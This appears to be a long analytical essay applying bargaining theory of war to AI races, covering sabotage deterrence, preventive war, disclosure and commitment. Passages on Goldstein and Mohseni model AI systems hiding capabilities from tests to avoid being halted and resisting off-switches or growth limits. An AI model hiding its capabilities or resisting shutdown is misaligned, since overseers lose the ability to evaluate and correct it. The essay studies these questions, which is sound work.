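Governments can use satellites to count tanks and aircraft, find large data centres and roughly estimate their computing capacity. But satellite images cannot show which algorithms run there or how capable the resulting models are. Capability is even harder to judge when companies keep their best models for internal use. A government could learn a good deal from spies inside its rival's leading project, but without them it would have to guess.

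*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that existing tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is stronger. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival has already broken into its computer systems. Both sides could then expect to win. A state that cannot measure its own models has nothing definite to disclose, so only the break-in is private information in Fearon's sense. The attacker knows about it and would lose the advantage by revealing it.

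More openness would probably help on the whole. But a government that learns its rival is close to a breakthrough may become more willing to attack.

### A lead that cancels earlier promises

States often keep agreements because they would lose trade, allies and military cooperation by breaking them. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore those penalties. If superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) gives a state such an advantage, that state may break promises it made beforehand. A rival may not object to superintelligence itself, and would presumably prefer a guaranteed share of the resulting wealth to a nuclear war, but it has no way to get that guarantee.

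Suppose A and B can each expect $30 from fighting over $100 today, and A offers B $50 to keep the peace. If A is about to become strong enough to take everything, B will get the $50 only if A keeps its word. B does better by fighting now unless it thinks A is more than 60% likely to do so, since 0.6 × $50 = $30. Proposals to reassure rivals are meant to raise B's estimate of that likelihood, and *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that they need only keep B's fear below the level at which it would attack.

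Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, infer that no superpower would allow a rival to turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might quickly develop "superweapons", perhaps including one that defeats nuclear deterrence. Its greatest advantage would be how quickly it could field one new weapon after another. They are most concerned about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. This could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. It could also produce an AI that nobody controls, which would threaten the leading state's allies as well as its enemies.

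### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to respond by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of stopping the project itself, so it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. In terms of bargaining theory, MAIM is meant to prevent the shift in power that would make states' promises worthless, rather than to make those promises more believable.

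Critics object that governments could easily misjudge a rival's progress and attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They claim that rational states cannot avoid escalation unless they adopt cooperative measures. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to make sabotage more predictable by discussing which developments would provoke it, agreeing on a ladder of responses and allowing inspections of data centres.

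Iskander Rehman of the research organisation RAND and two colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that kept going would have to spend heavily on defences, which would slow its research, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

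*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of the RAND critics, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious point at which a state should attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, most AI companies have poor security, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. But these conditions could change. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on threats of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

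The risk of war also depends on how long an intelligence recursion would take. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, argues that it might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years.

### Whether states would attack

States have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Leaders who have seen no concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either of them starting a war over research that looks harmless.

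The threat of nuclear war gives a state a strong reason to accept even a deal that its rival may break. If war would leave B with only $5 instead of $30, B should accept A's offer of $50 even if it thinks there is little more than a 10% chance that A will keep its word. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a government might take such a risk again if it could see a rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI builds better AI. An AI race could also lead to a more conventional war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

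The premise that leaders dismiss superintelligence looks weaker at the end of 2026 than it would have a few years earlier. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Donald Trump saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump was treating AI as a contest with a decisive prize, though not quite expressing a belief in superintelligence. They also suggest that AI coding agents, now crucial to AI engineering, may be an early stage of an intelligence explosion. If so, leaders increasingly have the concrete evidence they used to lack.

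Governments have not consistently acted on such beliefs, though. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, and that China is not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first. A leader may think AI is enormously important and still be unwilling to risk nuclear war over it.

Fearon himself doubts that AI would bring the decisive advantage the argument requires. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even a state with AGI would remain vulnerable to nuclear attack. If AI learned to break into nuclear command systems, states could disconnect them from outside networks. If it made missile defences perfect, a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country's cities, as traffickers do with drugs. A successful first strike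 on a rival's nuclear forces would require an enormous number of things to go right. Fearon therefore sees no case for attacking a rival to stop it from reaching AGI first. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, and he thinks efforts to restore deterrence could cause a dangerous arms race.

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage takes a gloomier view in the same collection. The Cold War became fairly stable only after governments had spent a long time developing strategy, diplomacy and confidence-building measures, whereas advances in AI could transform the situation within weeks or months. A state that believed its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless might strike on incomplete information. Fearon mostly asks whether the advantage would be real, but a government that merely thinks it might be could start a war. Fearon's argument would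 therefore do more to prevent war if governments accepted it.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and judge the absolute probability of preventive war to be low. They find that a leading state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than a lagging state is to attack to prevent a rival's.

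### War between AI systems and humanity

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, considers AI systems that can reason strategically, are about as powerful as humanity and have goals that conflict with people's. He leaves out vastly stronger AI because the bargaining model explains little about such unequal parties, where the stronger does not negotiate with the weaker.

Goldstein worries that people and AIs may disagree about who would win a war. Suppose that war would destroy 20% of the prize, people think they have a 70% chance of winning, and the AIs put their own chance at 60%. People then want at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the prize, and the AIs want at least 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. These shares add up to 1.04, so no split of the prize would satisfy both sides.

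Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely because nobody has fought a war like this before. An AI system's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win a war. AI systems are also hard to interpret and may behave unpredictably outside their training conditions, and biological weapons may be useless against them.

Goldstein recognises that uncertainty alone would not rule out a deal, because both sides might be equally unsure and reach similar estimates of their chances of winning. But people and AIs may analyse the same evidence very differently. People may also refuse to believe that AI could be a serious opponent, and put their own chance of victory close to 100%. Fearon would class both problems as departures from full rationality or shared beliefs. Better human judgement could correct the overconfidence, though people might have to trust an adversary's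 analysis to see their mistake.

The growth of AI's power is harder to deal with. Goldstein expects AI to keep improving, sometimes in sudden jumps, as developers use more data and computing power, and perhaps to improve faster once it can improve itself. Humanity might then prefer to fight early, before AI becomes more powerful. The two sides may be able to adjust their bargain if power shifts gradually, so sudden jumps are particularly dangerous.

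Some bargains would themselves shift power. If people let an AI improve itself a little, it also becomes a little stronger. If the AI accepts an off-switch, it becomes weaker in every later negotiation. Goldstein compares these disputes to the one over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would gain a military advantage.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, derives similar problems in a formal model with two periods. People can halt AI development after the first period, and they do so if they expect a worse deal in the second. Halting can leave both sides worse off than some division they might have reached later. A binding promise from the AI would avoid this loss.

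People also have to know when to halt. In Mohseni's model, a highly capable AI gains by hiding its capability if

cost of hiding < (1 − η) × V,

where η is the probability that a test detects the deception and V is what the AI gains if development continues. If tests catch 20% of such attempts, hiding pays unless it costs more than 80% of V. When highly capable AIs are not too common, and people would halt any they recognised, all of them hide in every pure-strategy equilibrium of the model. This includes AIs that share human goals, so hiding does not show that an AI is hostile.

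Goldstein also worries that a war between people and AIs would be hard to limit. In an illustrative game, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore benefits from holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies can base such expectations on borders, rivers or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AIs may have no civilians or territory for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

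Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, along with property rights and a place in democratic institutions. Other suggestions are to measure AI's capabilities better and to limit how fast they grow. Limits on growth deal most directly with the shift in power, but Goldstein's argument implies that AIs that want to improve themselves would have reason to resist such limits.

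### Better reasoning and new power

Most of this argument is about new sources of power and would apply even if nobody reasoned better. Two governments that became much wiser while their armies stayed the same would not find it harder to keep their promises. If one of them found a decisive weapon by luck, its rival would have the same reason to attack as if an AI had invented it. Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian railway in 1904, and the danger did not come from a rival's superior intellect in either case.

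Reasoning still matters indirectly, because an AI that reasons well may be able to design weapons and more capable successors. How much this shifts the balance of power depends on who has the AI. If two rivals improve at the same pace, neither necessarily gains an advantage, although new weapons might favour whoever attacks first.

Better foresight alone could also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues suggest that leaders who dismiss superintelligence are less likely to start a preventive war over it. An AI adviser that accurately predicted that a rival would become dominant would remove that protection, and might show a government that its best chance was to attack soon. But if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, an equally accurate adviser would tell the government that the rival's lead would not be decisive and that it had no need to attack.

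## What better inference does to private information

Fearon, following Harsanyi, argues that rational governments with the same evidence should agree on the odds of victory. Better inference would therefore remove disagreements that come only from the complexity of war, but it would do much less to resolve those that come from facts only one side knows.

### Disagreements that better reasoning removes

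No split satisfies both sides if their estimates of their own chances of winning sum to more than 1 plus the combined costs of war. Better analysis of shared evidence would bring the two sides closer to agreement about those chances, which can make a deal possible where there was none.

Fearon also cites a stronger result, published by the game theorist Robert Aumann in 1976, that rational agents cannot "agree to disagree" even if they have seen different evidence. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 70% and learns that B, an equally good reasoner, puts A's chance at 40%. A should conclude that B has seen something unfavourable to A, and B should conclude that A has seen something favourable. Once each knows the other's current estimate, and knows that the other knows its own, and so on, the two estimates must be equal. But this works only if the estimates are genuine, and a bargaining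 government has reason to give a false one.

Both results also assume a common prior, meaning that all parties assign the same probabilities to every possibility before anyone receives private information. Any later difference in their beliefs must then come from a difference in evidence.

One objection is that an agent can use the rules of probability to revise its beliefs but not to choose which beliefs to start with. Suppose A initially thinks a new drone defence is 80% likely to work in war, and B thinks it is 20% likely. Both watch a trial that is twice as likely to succeed if the defence works as if it doesn't. When the trial succeeds, A's odds rise from 4:1 to 8:1, or about 89%, and B's rise from 1:4 to 1:2, or about 33%. Neither has made a mistake, and they still disagree. After ten independent successes, both would be more than 99% sure. Enough shared evidence therefore brings them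 close to agreement, but there may be little such evidence about a kind of war that nobody has fought.

Defenders of the assumption can reply that if an AI knows its initial beliefs are an accident of its training, it has some reason to give weight to the beliefs of an AI with different training. That seems right, but it doesn't determine how much weight to give, and the two AIs could disagree about that as well.

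If military secrets mattered a great deal and leaders were rational, a government whose rival refused to back down should sometimes conclude that the rival was stronger than it had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revise their views of a rival's resolve. Military secrets may matter less than the theory suggests. Or leaders may fail to infer strength from a rival's refusal when they should, in which case better reasoners would behave differently from past governments.

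### Why a perfect reasoner may still risk war

In economics, the Coase theorem suggests that rational parties who can bargain freely will reach the outcome that gives them the most in total, which would rule out war. Baliga and Sjöström (2013) point out in *Bargaining and War* that the theorem requires complete information.

A and B agree that each has an even chance of winning a war. War would cost A 0.1. It would cost B 0.1 with probability 0.3 and 0.4 with probability 0.7. B knows its own cost, but A knows only the probabilities. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war. If B is indifferent, it accepts.

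If B's cost is 0.1, it expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from war, so it will let A have at most 0.6. If its cost is 0.4, it expects only 0.1 and will let A have up to 0.9. A can therefore demand 0.6 and be sure of getting it. If it demands 0.9 instead, it gets 0.9 with probability 0.7 and a war worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 with probability 0.3. Its average result is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

This is better than 0.6, so A demands 0.9 and there is a 30% chance of war. A has made no error. It knows that a deal exists whichever cost B has, and exactly how likely its demand is to start a war. A more intelligent A would do the same calculation and make the same demand.

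This is the risk-return trade-off: a larger demand brings a better settlement if the other side accepts it and a greater chance that the other side will fight. Fearon shows that it arises under broad conditions whenever A's own cost is low enough. If B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum M, for example, and the prize is large enough for A to make its preferred demand, his formula gives a probability of war of

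½ × (1 − cA / M).

With M at 0.4 and cA at 0.1, A demands 0.65 and the risk of war is 37.5%. The risk disappears only when A's own cost is at least as high as the highest cost B might have. A and B risk war here even though they agree completely on their relative power. Fearon uses this kind of case against the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who argued that such agreement makes war very unlikely.

Better inference could still help A estimate B's cost from indirect evidence, such as intercepted messages or the state of B's economy. But a better estimate can make war more likely. Suppose now that B's cost is 0.1 with probability 0.7. A demand of 0.9 would earn only 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55 on average, so A demands 0.6 and there is no war. Then A hires an analyst to report whether B's cost is high or low. If the analyst is right more than about 61% of the time, A is willing to demand 0.9 after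 a report of "high", and war follows whenever that report is wrong.

| How often the analyst is right | Probability of war |
|---|---|
| 60% or less | 0% |
| 65% | 24.5% |
| 80% | 14% |
| 95% | 3.5% |
| 100% | 0% |

A mediocre analyst makes A confident enough to gamble, and A loses the gamble less often as the analyst improves. A gains on average even from an analyst with 65% accuracy, so it has no reason to ignore the reports for the sake of peace.

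### Why B cannot simply tell A

B could try to prevent the war by announcing that its cost is 0.1. But A has no more reason to believe B than the two people dividing $100 had to believe each other, because a B with a cost of 0.4 would say the same thing to keep 0.4 instead of 0.1. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check. Fearon proves that in his version of this game, such statements change neither A's demand nor the risk of war, as long as A does not choose its demand at random.

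Diplomacy failed in July 1914 partly because German leaders could not tell from Russia's warnings whether it would fight. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia could not tolerate threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. German leaders knew that Russia would have said much the same if it had intended to give way.

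A rival can learn more from an action than from a statement if a less determined government would not have taken that action. Fearon's examples are building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public promises that would be politically damaging to break. Many of these actions are informative because they make war more likely. A government that mobilises to prove its resolve may make it harder for both itself and its rival to back down.

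Strength can be even harder to reveal than resolve. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had a far better intelligence service and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its army. It offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria several times in 1903. The Tsar's government did not want a war in Asia, but it thought Japan was too weak to start one and would have to settle for less.

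Japan would have gained by correcting this mistake if it could have done so safely. Fearon gives two reasons why it could not. Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its own troops. And if Japan had explained how it planned to win, Russia could have prepared, and the plan might no longer have worked. The second problem would remain even if Russia could verify everything Japan said.

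Better analysis in St Petersburg would have helped somewhat. Britain, as Japan's ally, had a more accurate view of the Japanese army, and the historian Ian Nish found that many Russians regarded Japan's forces with derision. But Nish suggests this attitude may have come from Japan's deliberate secrecy. A more careful Russian government would have been less sure of victory, though it still would not have known Japan's plans.

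### Secret costs and secret strength

Japan was hiding its strength, but B in the earlier example was hiding only its cost of fighting. Fey and Ramsay show in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* that this difference determines whether any procedure can guarantee peace.

When only costs are private, the two sides can avoid war by each taking a share equal to its chance of winning, which both sides know. In the example, A and B would each get 0.5. A expects 0.4 from war, and B expects either 0.4 or 0.1, so both accept. They would accept whatever their costs were, because war gives each side its chance of winning minus its costs. Neither side has to reveal its costs, so neither has a reason to lie about them.

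The parties may not use a peaceful rule even when one exists. A gets 0.5 under this rule but averages 0.75 by demanding 0.9, so it would make the demand if it could. Fey and Ramsay suggest that an arbitrator could propose the split to both sides. They also prove that a highly resolved state can do better on average than a less resolved one only under a procedure that carries some risk of war.

When strength is private, there may be no such rule. Suppose A and B are each equally likely to be strong or weak, and each knows only its own strength. If they are evenly matched, each has a 50% chance of winning. Otherwise, the strong side has an 80% chance. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A strong A therefore puts its chance of winning at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, and it wants at least 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 on average to stay at peace. A strong B wants the same.

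A peaceful procedure cannot give strong states more than weak ones. If it did, a weak state could claim to be strong and collect the larger share, since no war would test the claim. So every type of A and every type of B must receive at least 0.55 on average. The two sides would then need 1.10 in total, but there is only 1 to share. Yet if both sides' strength were publicly known, the bargaining range would be 0.2 wide in every possible pairing.

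Fey and Ramsay prove that this does not depend on how the parties bargain. Any negotiation has the same results as one in which each side privately reports its strength to a neutral mediator and has no reason to lie. If no such mediator can guarantee peace, no negotiation can, provided that either side is free to reject a settlement and fight. A superintelligent mediator would do no better unless it could verify the reports.

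Peace becomes possible if war is costly enough. In the example, the two sides' costs would have to add up to at least 0.3 instead of 0.2. Costs as large as the whole prize are always enough, though Fey and Ramsay think real wars are rarely that costly and a nuclear war might be. An outsider could also make up the shortfall by paying the two sides a total of 0.1 to settle.

### When a state has to learn its own strength

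The two states in the last example would have had no trouble reaching a settlement if neither had known its own strength. Each would have expected an even chance of winning and accepted anything above 0.4. Settling becomes difficult once they learn their strength, which states often have to do through exercises, weapons tests or proxy wars. According to *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026), one purpose of Russia's Zapad exercises in 1999 was to assess how aggressive Russian foreign policy should be.

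In their model, A makes B a single offer. B does not know its own strength at first, but it can spend resources to learn it before the offer arrives. A cannot see whether B has done so. Information is useful to B only if it might change B's decision. It is most useful when A offers exactly what an uninformed B expects from war, because B is then indifferent between accepting and fighting, and any news could change its choice. This is also the smallest offer an uninformed B would accept, so the best offer for A to make to an uninformed B is the one that gives B the strongest reason to learn.

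The risk of war is highest when learning is moderately expensive. In one of the paper's examples, B expects to get 0.25 from war, but the true figure could be anything from 0 to 0.5. The table shows the results of the model's formulas for different costs of learning, as shares of the prize.

| Cost of learning | A's offer to B | Chance that B learns | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.42 | 100% | 17% |
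| 0.01 | 0.40 | 95% | 19% |
| 0.04 | 0.30 | 74% | 30% |
| 0.06 | 0.26 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.07 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |

If learning costs 0.07, B does not learn and accepts 0.25, so there is no war. If it costs 0.005, B always learns. A knows this and offers 0.42, so B fights only if it discovers that it is very strong. At costs in between, A cannot be sure whether B has learned, and it offers less than 0.42. As the cost rises within this range, B learns less often, which by itself would reduce the risk of war. But A also offers less, which makes B more likely to fight when it does learn. The second effect is larger, so the risk of war rises with the cost.

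War can also become more likely in another way, when B's strength is very uncertain and the losses from war would be small. A then makes a low offer that, among informed rivals, only a weak one would accept. If B has not learned its strength, it rejects the offer. Gibilisco and colleagues call this triggering war by accident, since A would have offered more if it had known that B was uninformed. Learning prevents some wars in this case, because B may discover that it is weak and should accept. In one example, the risk of war is about 74% when B is sure to learn. The risk jumps to about 80% when learning takes just enough resources that B sometimes does without it, and falls as learning takes more.

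If AI made it much cheaper for a state to assess its own forces, by simulating campaigns for example, the effect on the risk of war would depend on the starting cost. In the table, a fall in cost from 0.07 to 0.06 raises the risk from zero to a third, and a further fall to 0.005 only halves it. In this model, war is therefore less likely when analysis costs very little than when it costs a moderate amount, but it is least likely when the state does not assess its forces at all.

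The model covers only one side's private learning, and Gibilisco and colleagues leave open what would happen if A could also learn or if B's findings leaked. Evidence that everyone can see may work differently. They cite Tchaouchev's research on the spread of gunpowder artillery in the fifteenth century, which found that uncertainty about cannon contributed to conflict at first, but that battlefield demonstrations later reduced conflict by bringing states' beliefs closer together.

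### Why faster offers do not always end a war

So far A has had only one chance to make a demand. In practice it could make a better offer after a rejection, and AI negotiators might do so within seconds. When B rejects the demand for 0.9, A learns that B's cost is 0.1. It could then demand 0.6, and the war would end almost immediately.

When only costs are private, A quickly lowers its demand to roughly what even the most resolved B would accept. A cannot credibly refuse to make another offer, and B can see that a lower demand will soon follow. B therefore has a reason to reject 0.9 and wait even if its cost is 0.4, so A gains little by starting high. Economists call this the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase's argument that a monopolist cannot keep its price high if buyers expect it to cut the price soon.

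In *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, Fearon and Jin (2021) model a government that makes offers to a rebel group while the two fight. In their main examples, a war without any settlement would last a year on average. If the rebels' only secret is their cost of fighting, the war lasts at most three months if the government makes offers monthly, and at most three days if it makes them daily.

The result changes if the rebels also have a little private information about their own strength. Suppose strong rebels would win 51% of the wars that one side wins outright, and weak rebels would win 49%. The war can then last up to nine months with monthly offers and about six and a half months with daily offers. Making offers thirty times as often therefore shortens the longest possible war by only about a quarter.

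The reason is that a rebel group that eagerly accepts good terms may be weak, just as a used-car seller who eagerly accepts a good price may be selling a bad car. Suppose A would win 80% of the time against a weak B and 40% of the time against a strong one, and war costs each side 0.1 of the value at stake. A strong B will not settle for less than 0.5. If A offers 0.5 and B turns out to be weak, A will regret the deal, because fighting would have been worth 0.7 to A and the deal leaves it only 0.5. When only B's cost of war is secret, A has no such regret, because B's cost does not affect what A would get from fighting.

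Fighting is worth 0.7 to A against a weak B and 0.3 against a strong one. If A thinks B is more likely to be weak than strong, A would rather fight to the end than offer the 0.5 that either type would accept. Sjöström's 2023 working paper *Long Wars* calls this the "lemons condition". When this condition holds, the expected length of the war stays above some minimum even if negotiation is instant and free.

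The published version of *Long Wars* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2026) derives a lower bound on a war's expected length. A strong B insists on a large share, and A will concede it only after B has fought long enough to show that it is strong. Suppose A is 60% sure that B is weak, and a weak B is 90% as likely as a strong one to survive each month of war. The odds that B is weak start at 1.5 to 1 and fall by a tenth every month, so they drop below even only after the fourth month, at 1.5 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.98. Ignoring any change in the value of fighting on, A will not offer a share of 0.5 before then. Faster talks would not shorten the four months, because A's evidence comes from B's survival.

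When fighting reveals strength slowly, the delay can be much longer. Fearon and Jin consider rebels who are either impossible to defeat or weak enough to collapse after three years on average. With weekly offers, the average war lasts about three years and the longest more than eight.

These figures assume that the government keeps to any offer the rebels accept. If it can return to war on learning that they are weak, weak rebels gain nothing by accepting generous terms, because accepting would reveal their weakness and the government would withdraw the offer. Fearon and Jin find that the government can then spend long periods making only offers that everyone knows the rebels will reject. It makes a serious offer suddenly, once the fighting has revealed enough. They think this fits the historical record, in which warring sides often hold to incompatible aims for years and then abruptly go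 to a peace conference. Faster negotiation would not shorten such a period, because the government won't make a better offer until the fighting reveals more.

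## Whether capable parties would prove what they know

If B could prove its strength, A would not have to guess, and would no longer face the risk-return trade-off that leads it to gamble on a high demand. AI may make such proof easier, since one program can let another inspect it. But a party that can prove what it knows may still have good reasons to keep it secret.

### How silence comes to signal weakness

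In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument now called unravelling. According to this argument, parties who can prove their secrets will often end up doing so, even if most of them would rather not.

Suppose B's chance of winning a war against A is 0.3 if B is weak, 0.5 if it is middling and 0.7 if it is strong. A thinks all three are equally likely, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. For simplicity, assume A always offers B a share equal to A's estimate of B's chance of winning. If B cannot prove its strength, A offers 0.5. A strong B expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, so it refuses, and the risk of war is one in three.

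Now suppose B can prove its strength. A strong B does so and gets 0.7. A then knows that a silent B is weak or middling, and offers it only 0.4. A middling B can do better by proving that it is middling, so only a weak B has any reason to stay silent.

| Who stays silent | A's offer to a silent B | Who gains by proving its strength |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, middling and strong | 0.5 | Strong |
| Weak and middling | 0.4 | Middling |
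| Weak | 0.3 | Nobody |

There is no war, and A learns B's strength even when B says nothing. The two sides do not have to go through these steps one at a time, since good reasoners can work them out in advance.

### Where the unravelling stops

The argument assumes A is sure that B could prove its strength. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) cites earlier research showing that the argument can fail when A doubts this. Suppose there is an even chance that B has no means of proof. A silent B may then be a strong one that can't prove it, and A's estimate for a silent B is 0.45. A weak B stays silent and gets 0.45 instead of 0.3. A strong B that can't prove its strength refuses the offer and fights, so the risk of war is one in six.

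Giving proof can also involve losses. A strong B gains 0.1 by proving its strength instead of fighting, so it will fight if those losses exceed 0.1.

The example also assumes that A shares the savings from peace. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer only 0.6 to a B that has proved its strength, which is what B expects from war. Proof then prevents the war, but A gets all the benefit, so B would not prove its strength if doing so were even slightly burdensome or risky. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies parties in this position, who lose their bargaining advantage once the other side knows everything about them. In some equilibria, such a party does worse than it would if it had no evidence to disclose.

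### How an informed AI can hurt the side it serves

In the three-type example, a weak B at worst gets a smaller share. A party that reveals its weakness to an attacker could lose much more. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, a paper from October 2026, gives an example in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker does not know which, and chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The table shows what each side gets.

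| Attacker's choice | Strong defender gets | Attacker gets against a strong defender | Weak defender gets | Attacker gets against a weak defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0 | −2 | −10 | 3 |
| Minor attack | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| No attack | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Without further information, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from no attack. It chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2.

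Now suppose the defender acquires a helpful AI that knows the defender's strength and can prove it publicly. When the defender is strong, the AI proves it and the attacker stays away. The attacker expects this, so it takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 when it is strong and −10 when it is weak, an average of −3.5 since the two are equally likely. The AI makes no mistake, because once the attacker expects a strong defender to prove its strength, staying quiet would only hurt a strong defender.

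Private advice can also leave its recipient worse off. In another of the paper's games, the defender can guess which of two equally likely states the world is in, or decline to guess. It loses 10 if it guesses wrong. Without an AI, the defender declines, the attacker plays its best move against that choice, and the defender gets 3. If an AI privately tells the defender the state, the defender always guesses correctly. The attacker expects this and switches to its other move, and the defender gets 2.

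In both games, the defender would avoid the loss if the AI could commit to staying silent before it learned anything. The results also depend on the attacker knowing that the AI exists. A state with an excellent intelligence system may therefore have reason to hide the system as well as its findings.

### Inspectors who see too much

DiGiovanni and Clifton show how a secret that has nothing to do with the dispute can stop a strong country from proving its strength. Suppose B has a 0.7 chance of winning if it is strong and a 0.3 chance if it is weak. A thinks there is a 25% chance that B is strong, and can make one offer. War costs each side 0.1, so a strong B will accept 0.6 or more and a weak B will accept 0.2 or more. If A offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4 for certain. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when B is weak and gets a war worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 when B is strong, for an average of

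0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

So A offers 0.2, and a strong B fights. Writing pS and pW for B's chance of winning when strong and when weak, A makes the low offer whenever it thinks the probability that B is strong is less than

(pS − pW) / (pS − pW + cA + cB),

which is two thirds here.

B could invite inspectors to confirm its strength. But A knows B has a weak point in one of two places, and the inspectors would find out which. Suppose a surprise attack on the right place would gain A 0.05 and cost B 0.15, while an attack on the wrong place would cost A 0.1. A will not attack on a guess, because it would lose 0.025 on average. Once the inspectors have reported, A would offer a strong B 0.6 and then attack the weak point, leaving B with 0.45. B expects 0.6 from war, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

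Inspectors who could confirm B's strength without seeing anything else would solve the problem. This may be hard to arrange for AI systems, because an AI might have to hand over its source code or all the parameters of a neural network to prove what it can do, and a rival could search these for weaknesses. Even when a country can prove any part of its secret without revealing the rest, war can still occur. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the paper, includes a game in which some such countries stay silent and fight.

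### Disclosure to a party that has bound itself

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is for A to commit itself before it learns anything. A promises to give B a share equal to B's chance of winning, as the inspectors find it, and not to exploit the weak point. B lets the inspectors in only if A has made this commitment. A strong B then gets 0.7 instead of the 0.6 it expects from war, and A gets 0.3 instead of 0.2.

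They prove a general theorem about such arrangements. The economist Françoise Forges had already extended the commitment folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues to players with private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton build on that version by letting players disclose their secrets conditionally, in a form that others can check. Each player submits a device that reads the other players' devices, then decides how to act and whom to tell its secret. Let tj be player j's secret and xj(tj) what j expects from the deal when it has that secret. The theorem holds that any outcome the players could reach, or any lottery over such outcomes, can be an equilibrium if, for every player and every secret,

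xj(tj) ≥ the most that j could expect if the others punished it.

No other result can be an equilibrium. Every efficient outcome that passes this test is therefore possible, including peace in the weak-point example.

If one player submits a different device, the others punish it by sharing their secrets among themselves and using them to hold its payoff down. They tell it nothing, because a player that knew their secrets might be able to defend itself. They don't need to know its secret to punish it. In the two-country case, if A refuses to bind itself, B keeps the inspectors out and fights no matter what A offers. A then expects 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5, compared with 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.6 under the deal.

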